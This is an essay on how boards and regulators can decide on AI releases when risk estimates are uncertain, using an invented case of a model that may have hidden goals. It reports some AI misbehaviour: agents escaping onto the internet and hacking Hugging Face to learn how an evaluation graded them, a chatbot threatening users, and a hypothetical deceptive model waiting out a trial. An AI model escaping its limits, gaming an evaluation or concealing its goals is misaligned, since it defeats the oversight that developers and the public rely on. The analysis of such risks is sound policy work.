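Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They know of three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and think none of them works for the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

One way to estimate the chance of extinction from AI is to count similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar enough has ever happened. Another is to use a trusted theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed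 up as numbers". In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median experienced forecaster put it at 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

A good track record doesn't help much either. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second exaggerates every danger with a probability below 1%, some of them enormously. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, with a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

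They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development on the basis of such numbers, and that whoever wants restrictions bears the burden of proof. They don't object to companies using forecasts in their own decisions, so the argument applies less to a developer's board than to a regulator.

Much of this criticism applies equally to reassurances. A developer who puts the risk of hidden goals at 1 in 10,000 also has no large set of similar cases or trusted theory to base that estimate on. The same doubt applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely.

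Comparable cases are still scarce, but less so than in 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Forecasters can count incidents like this to estimate how often agents escape their limits, but the counts are much less useful for estimating the risk of extinction.

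### What doubt does to high and low estimates

Ord and colleagues anticipated the objection that doubt about an argument could lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it. They agree that it could in general, but say that doubt tends to raise very low estimates and lower very high ones.

Take two invented arguments about the same model. A developer's argument puts the chance of serious harm over a year at 0.01%, and a critic's puts it at 40%. Suppose reviewers give each argument, considered separately, a 50% chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 1% if it failed:

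Developer: 0.5 × 0.01% + 0.5 × 1% ≈ 0.5%

Critic: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 1% = 20.5%

The same doubt raises the developer's figure fiftyfold and roughly halves the critic's. So the discount applies to warnings too, and in both cases it moves the estimate towards what the reviewers would believe without the argument, which here is 1%.

Most of the disagreement is about the fallback. Some plausible fallbacks are lower than the developer's figure of 1 in 10,000. Someone who thinks AI models are harmless unless proved otherwise might choose 1 in 100,000, in which case doubting the developer's argument would lower the estimated risk. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can estimate the risk that would exist if the model itself were wrong, and they are right that the fallback is a guess. But a board that leaves out the fallback and uses the developer's figure unchanged is still guessing, because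 it assumes that the risk would be the same if the argument were wrong.

### Whether to wait for better evidence

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may entrench rules that don't work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. AI changes faster than evidence about its risks accumulates. An earlier edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), suggested that early warning systems might ease the dilemma.

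Some people want more evidence before deciding. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) think this demand can prevent the evidence from appearing, because companies know the most about their models and often have reasons not to share what they know. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that a court might later read about.

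The paper also compares calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's tactics. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the science of AI risk is immature, while the US Surgeon General had already concluded by then that smoking caused lung cancer. But it is a fair warning that companies can benefit from delay. Casper and colleagues note that five of the seventeen people who wrote a well-known call for evidence-based AI policy had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose.

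Casper and colleagues' most useful distinction is between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. The researchers accept that weak science can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason not to postpone process rules, because registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers would all produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. One of the most relevant is an independent assessment of a model's risks, which none of the seven jurisdictions they compared fully required in February 2025.

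People who disagree about the danger could agree on much of this. The call for evidence-based policy that Casper and colleagues criticise applies its high standard of proof only to "highly committal" policies. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help even if the risk turns out to be negligible. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, takes loss of control much more seriously than they do, but also calls the science "nascent". Cotra thinks the greatest need is for more evidence, rather than for auditors to verify companies' claims, which are too vague to check, and wants investigators to publish enough for outsiders to reach their own conclusions. In the invented case, a regulator could require the developer to publish the detector's miss rate without first settling whether hidden goals are likely.

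But process rules don't decide whether a model should be released this month. The board still has to choose with the evidence it has.

### Big bang, low bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take a warning about it seriously. He criticises the journal *Nature* for an editorial that dismissed fears of AI catastrophe held by leading researchers in the field. To dismiss those fears safely, *Nature* would have needed to be extremely confident that the researchers were wrong.

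NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 for the space shuttle, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed after the Challenger disaster put it at about 1 in 100, which is 1,000 times higher. For AI that could threaten the whole species, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. The experienced forecasters' median of 0.38% is 38,000 times higher than that limit. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that the forecast is little better than a guess, but it would have to be too high by an enormous factor before the warning could be ignored.

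In the invented case, the principle has the strange consequence that a warning can change the decision even after reviewers discount it by 99%. Suppose they put the risk at 0.04%, just under the board's limit of 0.05%. A critic then proposes a new theory that implies a 20% chance of serious harm, and the reviewers think it has only a 1% chance of being right. The overall risk rises to about 0.24%, nearly five times the limit. To stay within the limit, they would have to be about 99.95% sure that the theory was wrong.

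Anyone could exploit this by inventing a frightening enough theory. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and describes consequences so extreme that even a tiny chance of them being real seems to justify handing it over. Price replies that decision-makers should rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that in AI the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. This won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't trust those probabilities.

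A better protection is to ask the critic for the same things as the developer: a mechanism, a prediction that could fail, and support from people with nothing to gain. A theory with none of these shouldn't be given even a 1% chance of being right. People can also invent theories in which delay leads to disaster, and without a mechanism there is no reason to believe those over theories in which release does, or the reverse. A developer can take a warning seriously without obeying it. Investigating a warning can take as little as a week of expert time, so the bar for doing so can be very low. The bar for cancelling a release should be higher, because cancelling gives up more.

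### Three ways to decide

We can compare ways of deciding by adding invented costs to the invented case. Suppose serious harm would cost $2 trillion, and holding the model back for a year would cost $1 billion in lost benefits. The expected cost of harm equals the cost of holding the model back when the chance of harm is $1 billion divided by $2 trillion, or 0.05%, which is the limit the board has been using.

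Suppose also that both theories have passed some independent tests. The reviewers' best estimate of the chance that the argument is unsound has fallen to 3%, but they think it could be anywhere from 1% to 30%. As before, the chance of harm is 1% if the argument is unsound and 0.01% if it is sound.

The standard approach is to choose the option with the lowest expected loss, which is the cost of harm multiplied by its probability. At 3% doubt the risk is about 0.04%, so releasing the model has an expected loss of about $0.8 billion. Delay would cost $1 billion, so the board releases the model. The philosopher John Broome defends this approach for climate policy even when nobody has firm probabilities, and tells decision-makers to "do your best with probabilities and values".

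Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in *Climate Change Assessments*, explain why some people want an alternative to using only a best estimate. Someone forced to put a number on the chance of heads might say 50% both for a coin that has landed heads in about half of 1,000 tosses and for one that nobody has tossed, yet many people would rather bet on the first coin. A board that uses only its best estimate has to treat the two bets as equal, so it can't show that preference.

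A more cautious board could work out the expected loss for every probability it considers reasonable, and choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Releasing the model has an expected loss of $0.4 billion at 1% doubt and $6.1 billion at 30%. Delay costs $1 billion at every probability, so this board would refuse to release the model. Bradley and colleagues consider the rule arguably too cautious, because it ignores everything except the worst figure. One compromise is to use a weighted average of the best and worst figures. The board would then release the model only if it gave the worst figure a weight of about 10% or less.

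Comparing worst cases can sometimes favour releasing a model. If refusing to release it might drive customers to a rival's more dangerous model, with an expected loss of up to $10 billion, the worst case would be worse under delay than under release, and the board should release the model.

Brian Hill, one of the three authors, has a third approach, in which the range of probabilities depends on what is at stake. The reviewers write down several ranges, each inside the next, and have more confidence that the wider ones contain the truth:

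| Confidence | Chance that the argument is unsound | Expected loss from public release |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% to 4% | $0.6 billion to $0.99 billion |
| Medium | 1% to 10% | $0.4 billion to $2.2 billion |
| High | 1% to 30% | $0.4 billion to $6.1 billion |

The board can use the narrow range for a minor decision, but for a major one it has to use a wide range and then apply a rule such as choosing the option whose worst case is least bad.

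Bradley and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person deciding whether to board a bus without a ticket and a government deciding whether to build a nuclear plant near a town. Both face a small, uncertain chance of a bad outcome. If every cost and benefit were 100,000 times larger for the plant than for the bus, the first two approaches would give the same answer in both cases. Under Hill's approach, people can take the chance on the bus and still demand more confidence about the plant.

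The invented developer could face a similar pair of decisions, one about a full public release and the other about offering the model to a small group of vetted users. In the second, the harm at stake and the loss from delay would both be a thousand times smaller. The table also covers the period before the independent tests, when reviewers put the chance that the argument was unsound at between 13% and 50%.

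| Approach | Public release, before the tests | Public release, after the tests | Small trial, after the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss, using the best estimate | Refuse | Release | Allow |
| Least bad worst case, over the full range | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Hill's approach, requiring high confidence for public release and low for the trial | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |

Before the tests, every figure in the range puts the risk over the limit, so the choice of approach makes no difference. It matters only once the range includes figures below the limit too.

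Climate scientists already provide much of what Hill's approach requires. Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC, the climate panel, grades its own confidence, and it judged with medium confidence that the chance of a sensitivity above 6°C was at most 10%. Bradley and colleagues give an illustration, consistent with the panel's findings, in which a high-confidence claim might have to allow for a chance of up to 20%. They recommend giving figures at more than one confidence level so that readers can choose the one that suits their decision. The invented developer could similarly say that the risk is at most 0.11% with medium confidence and at most 0.31% with high confidence.

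One weakness of the approach is that there is no common scale, so one team's "high confidence" may be another's "medium". Another is that the ranges are judgements, so a board that wants to release a model could ask for narrower ones. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the climate panel couldn't apply a related proposal coherently and might mislead people if it tried. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, defend that proposal, which they designed to make the panel's findings more consistent and easier to use in decisions.

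### How much evidence is enough

Under Hill's approach, someone has to decide how much confidence a decision requires, and science alone can't settle that. The philosopher Richard Rudner made this point in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has judged that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted more evidence that a drug contained no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk."

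Heather Douglas, whom Price quotes, gives examples of institutions that have made this choice openly. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Douglas thinks scientists should consider the consequences of their errors, as everyone else has to.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists could report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. But the people who build a deception detector have to choose how strong a signal must be to count as an alarm and which doubtful examples to leave out. Those choices affect the reported miss rate before any board sees it. Developers can at least say what they chose and how different choices would change the result.

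Bradley and colleagues want scientists to say how confident they are, and people who represent those affected to decide how cautious to be. This is still a good aim. Bradley and colleagues would involve policymakers at the start, so that scientists know which levels of confidence matter for the decision.

A developer is a poor choice to set the level alone. Suppose the invented developer's owners could lose at most $50 billion, through bankruptcy, while the public would bear the rest of the $2 trillion loss. If the owners also bore the whole $1 billion cost of delay, they would break even at a 2% risk, forty times the board's limit. Even if they knew the argument was unsound, the risk would be only 1%, so releasing the model would still be in their financial interest, and they would have no financial reason to care whether the argument was sound.

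Regulators can have the opposite bias, because the public blames them more readily for disasters than for benefits that never arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a democratic government owes people reasons for restricting their freedom. A legislature, or a regulator that answers to one, is probably best placed to set the level, if it considers what people lose through delay as well as the harm a release could do, and sets the level before it knows which model is up for release.

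### When waiting is worth the cost

A board that refuses this month can often reconsider later. Whether that makes waiting worthwhile depends partly on how soon better evidence will arrive.

Go back to the invented case before the independent tests, and take a reviewer who puts the chance that the argument is unsound at 13%. Releasing the model for the year would have an expected loss of about $2.8 billion, and refusing for the year would cost $1 billion. The developer now offers an independent test with the same pass rates as before, 90% for a sound theory and 15% for an unsound one. If it takes three months, the board can wait, release the model for the remaining nine months if the theory passes, and hold it back if not. Assuming that harm is equally likely throughout the year, the average cost of this plan is about $0.81 billion:

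$0.25 billion for the delay + $0.41 billion for a pass, then release + $0.15 billion for a failure, then refusal

Waiting for the test therefore saves about $190 million compared with refusing outright, before paying for the test. The saving falls to about $64 million if the test takes nine months, and if it takes more than a year, waiting is no better than refusing for the year. Because of the labelling problem, researchers don't know when they will have a convincing test for hidden goals, so a board that says it is waiting for one may in practice be refusing indefinitely.

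*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that by the time people understand a risk, intervening may have become more expensive or less effective. Failures can spread rapidly through connected systems such as power and communications, while an extra safeguard often adds only its own cost. But some problems can safely wait. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects waiting for conclusive evidence of severe harms, but would postpone work on certain risks until the relevant abilities are closer and mitigations are easier to design, partly on the grounds that AI progress doesn't usually involve large sudden jumps. That claim is also a theory, and scaling research supports it better for loss than for particular abilities. A board that relies on it to postpone a decision should discount it as it would any other theory.

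It also matters which choice people can undo. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that regulating AI too much would do far less harm than regulating it too little, and that a halt probably wouldn't last extremely long because people would remember what they were missing. That prediction about a halt is plausible for a company that pauses its own training, since its managers can restart it. A law is harder to reverse, because major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, as Bengio and colleagues note, and repealing a bad law could take just as long. An expiry date makes a law easier to undo, because the law lapses unless legislators renew it.

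Governments and companies can also make "if-then" commitments, which set out in advance what they will do if particular evidence appears. For example, a developer might promise to restrict access to a model if tests show that it could help a novice make a weapon. This lets the developer delay a safeguard until it is needed, but it only works if the tests detect the ability in time. An untested theory can therefore make both the safety case and the trigger unreliable.

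### A limited release

According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies neither waited for certainty nor treated the lack of it as proof of safety.

In the invented case, a three-month trial with vetted users would add little risk. Even at 30% doubt, its expected loss would be about $1.5 million, compared with $250 million for keeping the model from the public over the same period. The trial is worthwhile if it gives the board evidence that could change its decision and the developer can end it quickly.

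The developer would learn much more from the trial about the scaling forecast than about the detector. Skilled users would try new prompts and tools, and within weeks the developer could see whether they got more out of the model than the forecast predicted. But a model with hidden goals could wait for the trial to end, so the developer would still need to limit what the model could access.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers needed to run their own copy, the developer can't withdraw the model or add a safeguard that users can't remove. Before publishing the weights, the board should therefore be as confident as it would want to be for the most dangerous use anyone could later make of them.
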